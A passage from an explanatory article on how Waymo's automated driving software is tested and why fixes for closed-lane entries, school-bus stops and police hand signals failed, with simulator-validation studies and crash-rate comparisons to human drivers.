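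Waymo's software seems to have made a similar trade. According to the June filing, one cause of the entries was "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". If a program gives enough weight to avoiding traffic, it can rate a closed lane as the safest place to drive because the lane is empty. This explanation is an inference from one phrase, but if it is right, testing the program only against collisions might even have encouraged the fault.

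A tester could add a rule about closed lanes to the specification. In the notation used earlier, it might be

□ (in a closed lane → directed there)

where the arrow means "if the first is true, so is the second". The exception is necessary because police and road crews sometimes send traffic through a closed lane. The tester also has to define "closed". Three cones across a lane probably close it, but a single cone on the line may have been left behind by a road crew. The simulator then has to keep track of which lanes are closed, as well as where the cones are.

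The school bus case is different because the law already required a stopped car to wait until the bus's lights were off and its arm was in, and that rule is easy to specify. Any simulation in which the car drove on too early would have violated it. The August version presumably passed its tests because none of them placed a bus where the software would determine that it was blocking the way. Even a complete specification would not have exposed the failure without a test of that scenario.

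### Cones, gestures and slow police cars

Human drivers understand many signals that have little to do with the movement of nearby traffic. In a traffic break, for example, a police car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. A program that treats the police car as an ordinary slow vehicle will look for a way past it, as the Waymo on Highway 280 appeared to do.

Waymo's second November recall concerned police officers and other emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would assume the instruction still applied. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. It resembles the earlier example of a program that loses track of a car hidden behind a truck, since both depend on what the software keeps in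 memory. A test in which the officer stayed in view would not have revealed the fault. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, before it filed the recall.

Simulated traffic may not include any of this. Recorded driving contains very few traffic breaks for a model to learn from, and the simulated drivers in most of the experiments described earlier respond only to roads, traffic lights and one another. In their article on simulators that learn from data, Ma and colleagues argue that a model can be accurate and visually realistic and still leave out the evidence that should change a car's decision. Better estimates of probability can't correct that omission.

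No experiment supports this argument, and nobody outside Waymo knows how well its simulator represented cones or police officers. If it represented them well, the fault lay in the choice of tests.

Companies and officials can avoid part of the problem by telling the cars where not to go. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* reports that the state's new rules let local emergency officials electronically order automated vehicles out of an active emergency zone. Waymo has also improved its handling of planned roadworks. But a crew may put out cones earlier than planned or in a different lane, and a police officer who stops traffic after a crash has no time to update a map first.

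### Fixes that cover only the cases already seen

In April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs into planned roadworks, and Waymo then focused on closures and how its cars learned of them. A month later, cars near San Francisco failed differently, by driving between cones. Waymo changed how the software recognized and ranked construction zones, but cars entered them again in October. Three more entries followed three days after the November 6 update.

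In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, counts the April measures as the third quick fix that failed, after those for flooded roads and school buses. He wrote this in June, before the autumn entries. He argues that Waymo should have investigated on April 11 instead of waiting for five more cars to do the same thing, and that it is unwise to rely on tracking every hazard in real time. He also asks whether fixes have become harder because Waymo is moving toward software that learns the whole driving task, in which engineers can't simply correct one rule. Waymo's filings neither confirm nor rule this out.

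The public record probably exaggerates how often fixes fail, because a fix that works produces no further incidents or press coverage. The record also doesn't establish that the June update achieved nothing. The published accounts contain no entries between late June and October 1, which may mean that the update worked for most closures, or only that Waymo's November chronology starts in October. The three entries on November 9 are weak evidence about the update three days earlier, since all three cars entered the same closure and may have failed for the same reason.

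Waymo says it validated the school bus fix successfully, but incidents continued. The most likely explanation is that the tests resembled the failures already on record. In the cut-in example, suppose a developer knows only of crashes at gaps of 18 to 22 meters and adds a rule for that range. The repaired program passes every known failure case, but the car still crashes at gaps of 15 and 25 meters.

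A fix needs testing on cases that engineers didn't use to develop it. Waymo has 24 freeway entries on record, so its engineers could write a fix using those from Phoenix and test it on those from California. They could also vary each case by moving the cones farther apart, removing a sign or changing the time of day. If the fix passes the original cases but fails the variations, it hasn't corrected the underlying fault. These tests still can't include a kind of closure that no car has encountered.

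### Do simulated failures happen on the road?

A simulator can also give wrong results for the scenarios it does include. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) measured this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used a search program to generate encounters between a pedestrian and a simulated car running Baidu's Apollo. They then staged some of the safe and unsafe encounters on a California test track, using a real car running the same software.

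Track tests confirmed 62.5 percent of the unsafe results from simulation and 93.3 percent of the safe ones. A developer who investigated 100 simulated failures of this kind would therefore waste time on about 38 that don't occur in reality. That is acceptable because a few days of track testing can identify them.

The other error, passing in simulation but being unsafe on the track, matters more for release because developers have little reason to restage a test that the software has passed. It occurred in about 7 percent of the simulated passes. That is not a failure rate for ordinary driving, since the researchers chose cases they found interesting. They also staged only a small number of runs, with one car and one kind of encounter, so both percentages could be quite different for another system. Waymo's simulator is probably much more accurate than the one they used, which dates from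 before 2020. A similar comparison for Waymo that included construction zones would show how far its simulated passes can be trusted.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's figure of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, mentioned earlier, suggests that its testing has not failed in general. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo explain how they make such comparisons in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They count the crashes that Waymo has to report to NHTSA, regardless of fault, and compare them with police-reported crashes in the same cities. They adjust the human figures for crashes not reported to the police and for the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. Using data up to January 2025, they found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than the human benchmark.

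A study with the insurer Swiss Re, *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), provides a partial check by comparing liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles with claims for human drivers. Injury claims were 92 percent lower for Waymo, and property damage claims were 88 percent lower. The human figures came from Swiss Re's own records, which makes them more independent than Waymo's benchmark, but Waymo employees helped write the paper. Two different measures of harm therefore favor Waymo, by a margin too large for modest errors in the benchmarks to explain.

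Both studies cover driving from before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public, so they are weak evidence about freeways. Crash counts also don't measure whether a car was driving cautiously enough before a crash. In January 2026 a Waymo struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If that is correct, the car reacted better than an attentive human would have, but it may still have been going too fast for a street full of children.

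The absence of collisions in closed lanes is only weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three described earlier, 24 entries without a collision show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one entry in eight leads to one. If one entry in 50 ended with a car hitting a road worker, the chance of seeing no such collision in 24 entries would still be about 60 percent. The entries also came in clusters, so they provide even less evidence than 24 separate trials would.
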